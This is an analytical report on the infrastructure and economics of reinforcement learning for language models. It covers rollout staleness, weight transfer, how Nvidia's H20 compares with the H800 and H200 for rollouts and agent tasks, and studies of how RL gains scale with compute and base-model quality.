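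This ratio can become very large. If the older version gave a token a probability of 0.3 per cent and the current model gives it 30 per cent, the ratio is 100. If the rollout failed and has an advantage of −0.25, the token counts as −25, and a few such tokens can outweigh the rest of the batch. A bad update then produces a worse model, which generates the rollouts for the next update.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) traced much of the instability in their training to such ratios. The standard formula limits the ratio when a rollout succeeds but not when it fails. Capping it at 4 for failed rollouts made their training much more stable. In their system the ratios grew even without stale rollouts, because the learner made eight small updates from each batch and the weights had changed by the last one.

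For INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues ignored every token whose ratio fell outside the range from 0.5 to 5. They also discarded any rollout generated by more than eight versions of the model. Each update took about 25 minutes, so a rollout could run for roughly three hours before it reached the limit. They found that the ratios drifted even when generation and training used identical weights, because the software for each computes slightly different probabilities. If uncorrected, these differences could crash a run after several days. A new type of chip may add more. He and colleagues found that mixing three types of Nvidia chip had a negligible effect on learning, but they tested this only on a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

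It is still uncertain how much staleness a run can tolerate. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on rollouts up to four steps old, and its rewards rose just as they did in a synchronous run. Senghaas and colleagues allowed rollouts up to eight steps old, and rewards collapsed with the published algorithm GSPO but not with the algorithm they were using. Tolerance evidently depends on the algorithm, and these tests are weak evidence about models with a trillion parameters.

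Long rollouts are the most likely to go stale. A chip produces the most tokens in total when it works on many rollouts at once, but each one then advances slowly. Li and colleagues built a scheduler that moves long rollouts to chips with high memory bandwidth and gives cheaper chips large batches of short ones. The scheduler increased total tokens generated per second by up to 48 per cent and cut the time for 95 per cent of rollouts to finish by up to 64 per cent.

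### Sending the new weights back

After each update, the rollout chips need the new weights. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits. A link of 200 gigabits per second at full speed can send that in 40 seconds, less than 3 per cent of a 25-minute update. At 1 gigabit per second, the transfer takes more than two hours, so the rollout chips would fall several versions behind.

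Developers can shorten the transfer by sharding, or dividing the weights among several machines that each send a part over their own link. Eight links of 200 gigabits per second each would cut the transfer time from 40 seconds to five.

Compression can save far more, because an RL update changes each weight very little. Rollout chips commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers with only two or three significant digits, and most changes are too small to alter the rounded value. The learner therefore needs to send only the weights that changed. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that this makes the transfer 32 to 54 times smaller, or about 60 to 101 times smaller after further compression, and still gives the rollout chips exactly the same weights. Sending a trillion 16-bit weights in full over a 1-gigabit connection would take almost four and a half hours, but with both reductions it would take only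 about three to four and a half minutes. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes a system that can send these partial updates through storage shared between clusters, so the rollout chips need no direct link to the learner.

The rollout chips can also keep generating rollouts with the old weights while the new ones arrive. This avoids idle time but increases staleness. Jaghouar and colleagues' system took an average of 14 minutes to send 62 gigabytes of weights to machines around the world, so they designed it to train on rollouts two steps old.

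### What runs on distant and mixed machines have achieved

INTELLECT-2 shows most clearly that chips almost anywhere can generate rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model over two weeks in 2025. The learner ran in a central cluster, while volunteers around the world generated rollouts on whatever chips they had. In the main run, the volunteers took about 29 minutes to supply a full batch after each transfer of weights, and the learner took 21 minutes to process one. Because these stages overlapped, the learner's chips were rarely idle.

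The model improved only slightly. It scored 78.8 per cent on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, against 76.6 for QwQ-32B, the model it started from, and 67.8 against 66.1 on a coding benchmark. Its instruction-following score fell by about two points. QwQ-32B had already been through extensive RL, which left less to gain, so the run shows that the engineering works but is weak evidence of how much capability such runs can add.

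Jaghouar and colleagues estimate that rollouts used 4.5 times as much computation as the learner did. If a model with N parameters needs 2N operations to generate a token and 6N to train on one, the system would have generated more than 13 tokens for every one the learner used. Discarded rollouts may explain part of this ratio, since the system discarded many, but the estimate may also reflect the capacity of the volunteers' chips rather than the operations they performed.

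For INTELLECT-3, the company went back to a single cluster, with 512 H200s. The model has 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. Fine-tuning, RL and preliminary experiments together took two months. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME, against 82.0 for GLM-4.5-Air, which the Chinese company Z.ai had made from the same base model. The gain reflects RL together with the rest of post-training, including fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1.

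INTELLECT-3 also showed that adding rollout chips does not always produce more rollouts. With the standard software for distributing work, total speed soon stopped rising as the team added servers. When the team instead ran each server independently and divided requests among them, total speed rose in proportion to the number of servers.

He and colleagues tested mixed chips more systematically with their system, HetRL. They trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 64 Nvidia chips, of which 24 were A100s and the rest were weaker L40S and L4 chips. All the chips were in one testbed, and the team simulated long-distance connections by adding delays and limiting bandwidth. HetRL was up to 9.17 times as fast as existing systems, but those were mostly built for identical chips on fast networks.

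A better test for a company with new chips is how much speed the 40 weaker chips added to the A100s. With all the chips in one location, the full set was 1.57 to 2.0 times as fast as the A100s alone. With simulated distances between the chips, it was 1.09 to 1.77 times as fast. The extra chips multiplied total arithmetic speed by about 2.4 and total memory bandwidth by about 1.5, so HetRL used them well in one location but less well over long distances. The rollouts were short (at most 1,024 tokens), and longer ones would have depended more on memory bandwidth.

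### How much time the split saves

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, a book by Verma (July 2026), reports that separating rollouts from learning saves 25 to 50 per cent of the time per step. That makes training 1.3 to 2 times as fast, which is less than the three to five times that developers often cite. If generating rollouts takes R minutes and learning takes L, a step takes R + L when they run in turn, and the longer of the two when they run at once. Running them at once therefore saves at most half the time, which happens when R and L are equal.

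Verma worked at a small scale, with two servers of eight chips each, and calculated the figure from separate timings of each stage rather than running a split system. Generating a batch took about 12 seconds, and sending 27 gigabytes of weights over the fast links inside one server took 0.019 seconds. Large coding runs have much longer rollouts and spend more time waiting for the slowest ones, so avoiding that wait can save more. INTELLECT-3's mid-rollout updates doubled its speed, which suggests the same. Transfers between cities would take much longer than transfers inside a server.

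Overlap alone therefore cannot make a run three to five times as fast, but adding rollout chips sometimes can. In a run with 90 minutes of generation and 10 minutes of learning, overlap reduces the cycle from 100 minutes to 90. If a shipment then triples the number of rollout chips, generation takes about 30 minutes, and the run goes more than three times as fast as it did originally. With nine times as many rollout chips, generation takes 10 minutes. Adding more beyond that does not speed up the run, because learning still takes 10 minutes.

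INTELLECT-3's developers had already balanced the rollout and learner sides, so extra rollout chips alone would have done little to speed up its updates. A company in that position can use the new chips to make more attempts at harder tasks and train only on the most informative ones. It can also run the rollouts on the new chips and move its existing, faster chips to the learner. Researchers have tried this with H20s in two systems, RollArt and AReaL-Hex. In a run laid out like INTELLECT-3, moving the rollouts would free 44 of the 60 servers, which already have the fast links that a larger learner needs.

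## How well does the H20 do the work that RL requires?

The H20 generates tokens about as fast as an H800, which costs nearly three times as much. But it has only about 15 per cent of the H800's arithmetic speed, which limits how fast it can process input and update weights. It therefore suits rollouts in which the model reads a short question and writes a long answer, as in mathematics. It suits coding agents less well, because they also read files, error messages and test results over dozens of turns.

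### What the specifications predict

The table below gives the specifications of the H20 and the H800 from *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H200, but that figure assumes a mode that skips half the weights. The ordinary speed is half that.

| | H20 | H800 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 148 | 989.5 | about 989 |
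| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 4.0 | 3.35 | 4.8 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 | 141 |
| Link speed within a server (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Operations per byte fetched | 37 | 295 | 206 |

The last row is the first row divided by the second. In the time an H20 takes to fetch one byte from its memory, it can perform 37 operations. If a task needs fewer than 37 operations per byte, the H20 spends part of its time waiting for data, and the task is **memory-bound**. If it needs more, the chip's arithmetic speed is the limit, and the task is **compute-bound**. On the H800, a task is compute-bound only above 295 operations per byte.

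To generate one token of one rollout, a chip fetches each two-byte weight from memory and performs two operations with it. At one operation per byte, both chips leave almost all their computing capacity unused. Operators therefore run rollouts in batches, so that the chip fetches each weight once and uses it for the whole batch. The number of operations per byte then rises with the number of rollouts, from 20 for a batch of 20 to 200 for a batch of 200.

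If we ignore the KV cache, batch size decides which chip is faster. In batches of up to 37 rollouts, both chips are limited by memory bandwidth, and the H20 is 19 per cent faster because it has more of it. Beyond 37, larger batches no longer speed up the H20, but they still speed up the H800, which overtakes it at about 44 rollouts and is 6.7 times as fast at 295. An RL run must generate thousands of rollouts, so developers have every reason to use larger batches than those behind the 20 per cent claim.

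### How the KV cache helps the H20

The KV cache often prevents large batches. A model with 32 billion parameters has 64 gigabytes of 16-bit weights, which leaves 32 gigabytes free on an H20 and 16 on an H800. In a model built like Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, the cache takes up about 0.26 megabytes per token, so a rollout that has reached 8,000 tokens needs 2.1 gigabytes. The H20 has room for 15 such rollouts and the H800 for only 7. To generate the next token of each rollout, a chip has to read the weights and all the caches, which takes about 24 milliseconds on either one. The H20 therefore generates about 630 tokens a second and the H800 about 300.

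Operators can reduce this problem by spreading each copy of the model over several chips. Gao and colleagues use four for a model of this size. The table shows the most tokens per second that four chips could generate if rollouts filled all the available memory and the software added no delays.

| Average length of rollout so far | Four H20s | Four H800s | Four H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 9,100 | 41,000 | 61,000 |
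| 8,000 tokens | 6,400 | 5,100 | 8,100 |
| 32,000 tokens | 1,600 | 1,300 | 2,000 |

At 1,000 tokens, more than a thousand rollouts fit in memory, and the H20s are compute-bound. At 8,000 tokens, four H20s have room for about 150 rollouts, and most of the data they read is cache. Each rollout has its own cache, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the amount read per rollout. In this model, the chip performs only about five operations per byte of cache, far below the 37 at which even the H20 becomes compute-bound. All three chips are therefore memory-bound at this length, and the H20s are about 25 per cent faster than the H800s.

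A single batch can pass through both conditions. Li and colleagues show that a batch shrinks as short rollouts finish, while the remaining rollouts grow longer. They did not test the H20, but by the calculation above, H800s would be faster early in the batch and H20s near the end.

Gao and colleagues count one H800 as costing the same as 2.85 H20s. At that price ratio, a given budget would buy about 3.5 times as much text on H20s as on H800s at 8,000 tokens, but at 1,000 tokens it would still buy about 1.6 times as much on H800s.

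Developers can also store the weights in fewer bits. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) lists several systems that generate rollouts with 8-bit weights and one that uses 4-bit weights. At 8 bits, each chip fetches half as much data, and the H20's arithmetic speed doubles to 296 trillion operations a second, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*. The H800's speed also doubles. The H20 still becomes compute-bound at 37 rollouts, so 8-bit weights speed up both chips but do little to change which is faster.

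A mixture-of-experts design favours the H20 much more. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses only about 3 per cent of its parameters for any one token, but different tokens use different ones. For a large batch, the chips therefore fetch almost every weight but do little arithmetic with each. A group of H20s would become compute-bound at about 1,200 rollouts instead of 37.

### Mathematics at equal cost

*AREAL-HEX* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared H20s and H800s in complete RL runs, using asynchronous RL to train models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. It assumed rental prices of $5.28 an hour for an H800 and $1.85 for an H20, so 32 H800s, 88 H20s or 24 of each cost between $163 and $171 an hour.

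H20s generated rollout tokens 2.72 times more cheaply, while H800s trained on tokens 3.12 times more cheaply. Since an H800 costs 2.85 times as much to rent, one H20 must have generated rollouts at about 95 per cent of an H800's speed but trained at only about 11 per cent. Its advantage in rollouts came entirely from its price. (The underlying table gives costs of around half a cent per token, which is thousands of times too high to fit the speeds reported elsewhere in the paper. The unit is probably wrong, but this does not affect the ratios.)

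With the same budget, mixed clusters processed 1.31 to 1.50 times as many tokens per second as clusters of H800s alone, and 2.29 to 2.76 times as many as clusters of H20s alone. A buyer who had to use one type of chip for the whole run would therefore have done better with H800s, which were about twice as fast as H20s for the same money with the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.5 times as fast with the 14-billion one.

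The H20 clusters were weak at training. Updating a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 192 billion operations per token, so even at peak speed an H20 can train on only 770 tokens a second. It can generate about 1,600 a second when rollouts average 8,000 tokens. About two thirds of an H20-only cluster would therefore have to be used for training, compared with about a fifth of an H800-only cluster. Yan and colleagues also found that training became less efficient when they spread it over many H20s. This probably explains much of the gap between the H20-only and H800-only clusters, because by their figures the combined cost per token of generation and training is nearly equal for the two chips.

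They describe five H20s as theoretically equal to one H800, and say that even five could not match its training speed. Based on the specifications in the table above, it would take 6.7 H20s to equal one H800, and the measured costs imply about nine. Five is right only for the H800 as they list it, with 756 trillion operations a second and 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Nvidia gives those figures for a slower, plug-in version of the H100. The link speed they list matches the ordinary H800, so the other two figures may be mistakes. If they did test a chip with only 2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, their results overstate how well the H20 handles rollouts compared with an ordinary H800.

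Another of their tests is closer to the situation of a company that already has good chips and receives H20s. They looked for a mixed cluster as fast as 24 H800s and found one with 32 chips that cost $86.64 an hour instead of $126.72. At their prices, it must have contained 8 H800s and 24 H20s, so the H20s did the work of the other 16 H800s. At the same ratio, a company with 24 H800s could add 72 H20s and run about three times as fast. Yan and colleagues found that speed per dollar stayed roughly constant between 24 and 56 chips, but a large run uses thousands.

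The link between the two types of chip was slow, at 1.5 gigabytes per second. Sending new weights for the 14-billion-parameter model took 113 seconds, compared with 26 seconds in the H800 cluster. These transfers took up 13.5 per cent of training time on average, but the mixed clusters were still faster.

### Agents that take many turns

Gao and colleagues at Alibaba and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology tested whether the H20's advantage holds for agents. They generated rollouts from an 8-billion-parameter model on six H20s and on two H800s, two sets of chips that cost about the same. On GEM-Math, where the model solves mathematics problems in fewer than five turns with long reasoning in each, the H20s took 49% to 79% as long as the H800s, depending on the batch size.

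FrozenLake is a game in which the model guides a character across a grid over 20 to 100 turns. The H800s finished it faster, in as little as 53 per cent of the time the H20s took. In that case, each H20 did only about 18 per cent as much work per second as each H800, which is close to what their arithmetic speeds would predict, since an H20 has 15 per cent of an H800's speed.

The difference comes from prefill, because the model has to process new text every turn and that processing is compute-bound. Suppose the 32-billion-parameter model works on a coding task for 40 turns, and in each turn it generates 200 tokens and receives 800 from its tools. The table gives the chip time this would take at peak speed.

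| Work in one rollout | H20 (seconds) | H800 (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 8,000 tokens | 13 | 16 |
| Reading 32,000 new tokens, if the cache survives between turns | 14 | 2 |
| Reading the whole history again every turn, if it does not | 351 | 53 |

If the cache is kept between turns, a rollout takes about 26 seconds of chip time on H20s and 18 on H800s, so it costs less on the H20s, which are a third of the price. If the model has to reprocess the whole context each turn, a rollout takes about 364 seconds on H20s and 68 on H800s, and it costs almost twice as much on the H20s.

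While a rollout waits for its tools to run, its cache takes up memory that another rollout could use, so the software may discard the cache and have to reread the rollout later. Weight updates also cause rereading. RollArt lets unfinished rollouts continue after an update, but it first rebuilds their caches with the new weights. If each H20 in this example held 15 rollouts averaging 20,000 tokens, rebuilding their caches would take more than two minutes at every update. An H800 would take about 16 seconds to rebuild the caches of the 12 rollouts it could hold.

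The H800s did better on FrozenLake even though Gao and colleagues had enabled cache reuse between turns. Perhaps FrozenLake requires processing more input per token generated than this example does, or perhaps the software discarded many of the caches. The model was also small, which leaves room for large batches, and these give the H800 an advantage even in decode.

Gao and colleagues then compared three larger groups of rollout chips that cost about the same: 72 H800s, 208 H20s, and a mix of 64 H800s and 24 H20s. Each group ran a mixture of tasks, with 32 H800s as the learner. The H20-only group was the slowest. In the mixed group, the H20s ran mathematics and some games, while the H800s ran tasks with a lot of reading. Its training steps were 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as the H20-only group's and 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as the H800-only group's. Gao and colleagues list only 32 H20s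 among their test equipment, so they may not have run the 208-chip group at full size.

RollArt can also divide a single rollout between the two types of chip, with H800s reading and H20s writing. Gao and colleagues tested this on software-engineering tasks against a baseline in which each chip did both jobs. Dividing the work made rollouts only 3 to 5 per cent faster with a 32-billion-parameter model that uses all its weights for every token, but 11 to 21 per cent faster with a mixture-of-experts model of similar total size. The best arrangement for both models was 16 H800s and 16 H20s, so this method still needs plenty of chips with fast arithmetic.

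### Slow transfers and failed environments

RollArt also measured a link running far below its rated speed. Sending the 61 gigabytes of a 32-billion-parameter model from the training cluster to the inference cluster took 30 seconds over a 200-gigabit-per-second connection, but would have taken less than three at full speed. At the measured rate, a terabyte of weights would take about eight minutes instead of 40 seconds.

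A faster 400-gigabit link cut the 30 seconds to nine. RollArt also avoids most of the waiting when links are slower. Its learner sends the weights to a storage server, and the rollout chips collect them from there while they keep working. For the same model, sending and collecting the weights took 157 seconds in total but interrupted the rollouts for only 9.6 seconds.

In one test, an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, using 32 H800s. When nothing went wrong, a training step took 366 seconds on average. The model's reading and writing took 54 per cent of that time, weight updates 23 per cent and starting the environments 15 per cent. If new chips tripled the speed of reading and writing alone, a step would still take about 234 seconds, so the run would be only 1.6 times as fast.

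Gao and colleagues report that some environments fail to start properly in about one step in ten. Those steps took 513 seconds on average, and starting environments accounted for 78 per cent of the rollout stage. To start an environment, a machine has to download an image, a file containing the code repository and all the software it needs. When hundreds of machines do this at once, they overload the network and the disks, and some environments take minutes to start. New AI chips would make this worse if their owner used them to run more environments at once over the same network.

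Alibaba had this problem in a production run on more than 3,000 chips, where long start-up failures affected 7 of 60 steps. Its engineers then stored the images locally, after which more than 99.99 per cent of environments started successfully, nearly all within a minute. RollArt can also start more environments than it needs and drop the slowest. In a separate test on mathematics tasks, this made rollouts up to 1.62 times as fast.

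The production run lasted a week and trained a mixture-of-experts model with hundreds of billions of parameters for Qoder, Alibaba's coding product. Gao and colleagues do not say which chips it used. They report that their rules for assigning tasks to different types of hardware needed no adjustment during the week, so the cluster probably contained more than one type. The run is evidence that RL on separate groups of chips works at this scale, but not that H20s can supply the rollouts.

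Five chips generated rollouts for every one in the learner, compared with 2.75 in INTELLECT-3's system. The learner was still idle for up to 62 per cent of a step because too few rollouts had finished. Gao and colleagues calculate that removing all this waiting would cut total training time by 22 per cent. Adjusting the ratio of rollout to learner chips and the use of caches had a larger effect, making the first 25 steps 1.66 times as fast.

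### Training entirely on H20s

A company with only H20s can still do RL. *DAPO*, a project by ByteDance Seed and Tsinghua University, trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model on mathematics using 128 H20s for both rollouts and learning. The model scored 50 per cent on the 2024 AIME competition, which was better than DeepSeek's earlier result with the same base model and took half as many training steps.

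verl's *Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the open-source software that the DAPO team used, links to training records for a run on 128 H20s that scored 44 per cent and two on 128 H800s that scored 50 and 52 per cent. The H20 run used an early version of the method without two of its improvements, so its lower score does not mean that H20s produce worse models. Neither page reports how long the runs took, which is what the choice of chip would affect.

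Larger models also fit on H20s. verl's *Training DeepSeek 671b* provides a script for RL on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 using 512 H20s. A later version of the instructions lowers the minimum to 96 H20s, or 32 for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. At these minimums, the software moves much of the training data out of the chips' memory and into 1.6 terabytes of ordinary memory in each server. Moving the data slows the run, and the instructions recommend more servers for greater speed. The instructions show that H20s have enough memory for the job, but give no evidence that a run would finish quickly.

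H20s may have been used for pretraining too. Tencent pretrained Hunyuan-Large, which has 52 billion active parameters, on 7 trillion tokens, and the Institute for Progress believed it used H20s. The run would have needed about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10,000 H20s would take about six weeks and 10,000 H800s less than a week. Pretraining on H20s is therefore possible, but it is slow and needs many chips.

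### The 2025 argument and coding agents

When American critics called the H20 dangerous in 2025, the best-known example of large-scale RL was DeepSeek's R1, which learned largely from math and programming problems that it answered in a single turn. The critics were right about rollouts for that kind of training. An H20 generates long answers nearly as fast as an H800 for about a third of the price, and Yan and colleagues' runs show that it can take over rollouts from better chips.

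Developers have since moved much of their RL to agents, where the case for the H20 is weaker. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a study for the Council on Foreign Relations, that memory bandwidth often matters more than processing power for inference. This is true when a model is writing tokens but not when it is reading them, and an agent may read several times as many tokens as it writes. Gao and colleagues' comparison suggests that a company building a rollout cluster for mixed agent tasks would do better to buy H800s than H20s alone.

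That evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters and contexts of up to 32,000 tokens. The largest Chinese models are much bigger, and most are mixtures of experts, so their decode suits the H20 better. DeepSeek's small KV caches are also easier to keep between turns, which avoids rereading, but Somala noted that they can make arithmetic the limit again. The H20 may therefore do better with a large coding agent than it did in RollArt's tests, but confirming this would require a test on such a model.

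How much a shipment of H20s would speed up agent training depends heavily on which chips the buyer already owns. A company with H800s from before October 2023 can use those to train the model and process its input, and use the H20s to generate output. Without such chips, a company has to use H20s for all three tasks, as the DAPO team did, and most of its new chips would do work at which they are six or seven times slower than H800s.

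The H200 avoids this problem because it is faster than the H20 at every stage of an RL run. A buyer could use the same shipment for both the learner and the rollouts and move chips between them as the tasks changed.

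## How much does more reinforcement learning improve a model whose pretraining is finished?

New chips can raise capability through RL only if more RL still improves the model. In experiments, scores climb quickly once training gets going and then level off, after which even ten times as much compute adds very little. The gain from new chips therefore depends on how much RL the owner's model has already had and on how good its base model is.

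### An S-shaped curve

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) was the first large systematic study of this question, using more than 400,000 hours of chip time on Nvidia's GB200s. The researchers mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They kept 1,000 problems out of training and had the model try each one 16 times after every 100 updates. Its score was the share of correct attempts.

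The scores followed this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the compute used for RL so far, and R(C) is the score at that point. The score starts at R₀ and approaches a **ceiling**, A, which it would reach only with unlimited compute. The **midpoint**, C_mid, is the compute at which the score has made half of its total gain. The **steepness**, B, determines how much compute is needed to go from the bottom of the curve to the top. On a graph where each step along the horizontal axis is a tenfold increase in compute, the curve looks like a stretched S.

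Suppose a model starts at 0.30 and has a ceiling of 0.70.

| RL compute relative to the midpoint | Score if steepness is 1 | Score if steepness is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 times | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 100 times | 0.70 | 0.70 |

With a steepness of 1, the first tenfold increase in compute raises the score from 0.34 to 0.50, the second raises it to 0.66, and the third only to 0.70. With a steepness of 2, almost all of the gain comes within a factor of ten on either side of the midpoint. Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the total gain then takes nine times as much compute, compared with 81 times at a steepness of 1. Khatri and colleagues measured steepnesses of about 1.8 to 2.0 when they compared versions of their method.

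A shipment that triples the compute for a run can therefore raise the score a lot or hardly at all. If the run is at the midpoint, tripling its compute raises the score in this example from 0.50 to 0.60 when the steepness is 1, and to 0.66 when it is 2. If the run has already used ten times the midpoint compute, tripling adds at most about 0.02.

A developer can estimate its position on the curve before committing its chips. Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 chip-hours of their longest run and predicted the rest. The scores stayed close to the prediction up to 100,000 hours. Scores for a larger mixture-of-experts model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, also followed the predicted curve. When they repeated one run three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 in either direction. Forecasts are not always this accurate; *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang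 and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy of such curves varied with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling applies to one model, one set of training problems and one training method. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 just by calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers. This reduced the small disagreements between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them, which had also troubled INTELLECT-3's developers. In the example above, a gain of 0.09 near the top of the curve would be worth more than any amount of extra compute. (Once Khatri and colleagues had made their other improvements, the change mattered little for the 8-billion-parameter model, though it still helped Scout.)

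Other changes raise the ceiling on a model's performance but need more compute before they help. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it improved more slowly at first but ended higher. Larger batches had the same effect. With small batches, scores on outside tests also stopped rising even while scores on the held-out problems continued to improve. New chips can therefore provide the compute to train a model further with the same method, or to switch to a slower method with a higher ceiling.

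A better model also reaches a higher maximum performance with RL. Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters per token, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute.

These results come from mathematics problems, with coding problems added in one run. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues left multi-turn agents to future research. A coding agent may well have a similar kind of curve, but its midpoint and steepness could be very different.

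### How the base model limits the gain

Comparing RL on stronger and weaker base models takes a lot of compute because each base model has to be pretrained. Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by using chess, where even tiny models can play reasonably well and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on between 200 million and 52 billion tokens of human game records.

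Next, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on examples that wrote out several possible continuations of a game before choosing one, much as a reasoning model thinks before it answers. They then used RL to train the models on chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move of the solution was right and 0 otherwise. For the RL stage, they used models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters, each saved at several points in its pretraining. This gave 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with 1,000 to 5,000 updates per run.

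The share of puzzles that a model solved on one attempt followed a simple law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

L is the model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. N is its number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the compute used for RL, and C_ref a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The law is log-linear, so every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, g, to the score.

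This is compatible with the S-shaped curve, whose middle part is nearly straight, and most of the chess runs ended before they levelled off. Only the 20-million-parameter model had runs long enough to fit an S-shaped curve, and its ceiling was also higher when its pretraining loss was lower.

Under this law, a stronger base model starts higher and also gains more from the same RL compute. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and the rank correlation between the two strengthened from 0.93 to 0.99 as RL compute increased. The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute also rose with the number of pretraining tokens, with a correlation of 0.84, and to a lesser extent with model size. For example, a strong model might start at 0.40 and gain 0.10 per tenfold increase, while a weak one starts at 0.30 and gains 0.06. After a hundredfold increase, they score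 0.60 and 0.42, so the gap widens from 0.10 to 0.18. The exception in the chess data was easy puzzles, where the strongest models had little room to improve.

Shen and colleagues also studied how to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share for RL rose from 5 per cent of all operations with a small budget to 32 per cent with a large one. For other sizes, they used the law to predict the best share, which was about 20 per cent for 50 million parameters and 28 per cent for 680 million. RL's share of chip time would probably be higher, since generating rollouts uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. These percentages may not apply to leading language models, which are thousands of times larger, but a developer that has already used a lot of compute on pretraining should probably still use a larger fraction on RL.

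The researchers checked the pattern on a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They saved the model at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens of pretraining, fine-tuned each version, and then trained it with RL on about 25,000 mathematics problems. Versions with longer pretraining again scored higher after the same RL and improved faster.

The content of pretraining matters as well as its length. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on the same 50 billion tokens. The larger model scored higher on competition mathematics but gained no more from RL than the smaller one did. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from RL.

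A company with a finished base model can still use some of its new chips for midtraining on relevant text before it starts RL, or mix such text into the RL itself. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) mixed text containing worked solutions into the end of pretraining and all of RL for a model with 124 million parameters. The model solved more reasoning puzzles than one trained in separate stages with the same total compute.

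### New abilities or more reliable ones?

In the chess experiments, RL steadily raised the share of puzzles solved on one attempt. But for the larger models, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) hardly changed and sometimes fell slightly. Using the same compute for more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than RL did. This suggests that much of RL's effect is to make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally, which researchers call sharpening.

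The best-known evidence for this view is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on mathematics, coding and problems that include images. The RL-trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when each had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts.

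RL can raise a model's average score while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 10 per cent of attempts and problem B on 2 per cent. After RL, it solves A on 60 per cent of attempts and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt has risen from 6 to 30 per cent. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

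Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' results, since a model that tries hundreds of answers may hit the right number by accident. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the reasoning for the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same in coding, where guessing is hardly possible because a program has to pass every test.

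Later work has found similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a small model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes a base model that solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, while its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 20 and none of the other 10. Verma's team cancelled a longer RL run as a result. Thirty problems is a small sample, and Verma concedes that a different method with longer training might have done better.

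The usual explanation is that RL can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the model's attempts. If every attempt at a task fails, the model learns nothing from it, so it gets no guidance on the problems that most need a new approach. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewarding models for producing one particular sentence. A model that already produced it about 3.5 per cent of the time showed no visible progress for 40 steps, then learned to produce it reliably. A smaller model that produced it about 0.5 per cent of the time never learned to do so.

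Extra chips might help by allowing more attempts at each problem. A model with a 0.5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about an 8 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and a 72 per cent chance in 256. Experiments so far show little benefit from extra attempts. Khatri and colleagues saw no clear difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem when the total batch stayed the same size, and Bansal and colleagues found that more attempts did not change the final result. However, neither group concentrated the extra attempts on problems that the model almost never solves, where they should help most, based on the arithmetic above.

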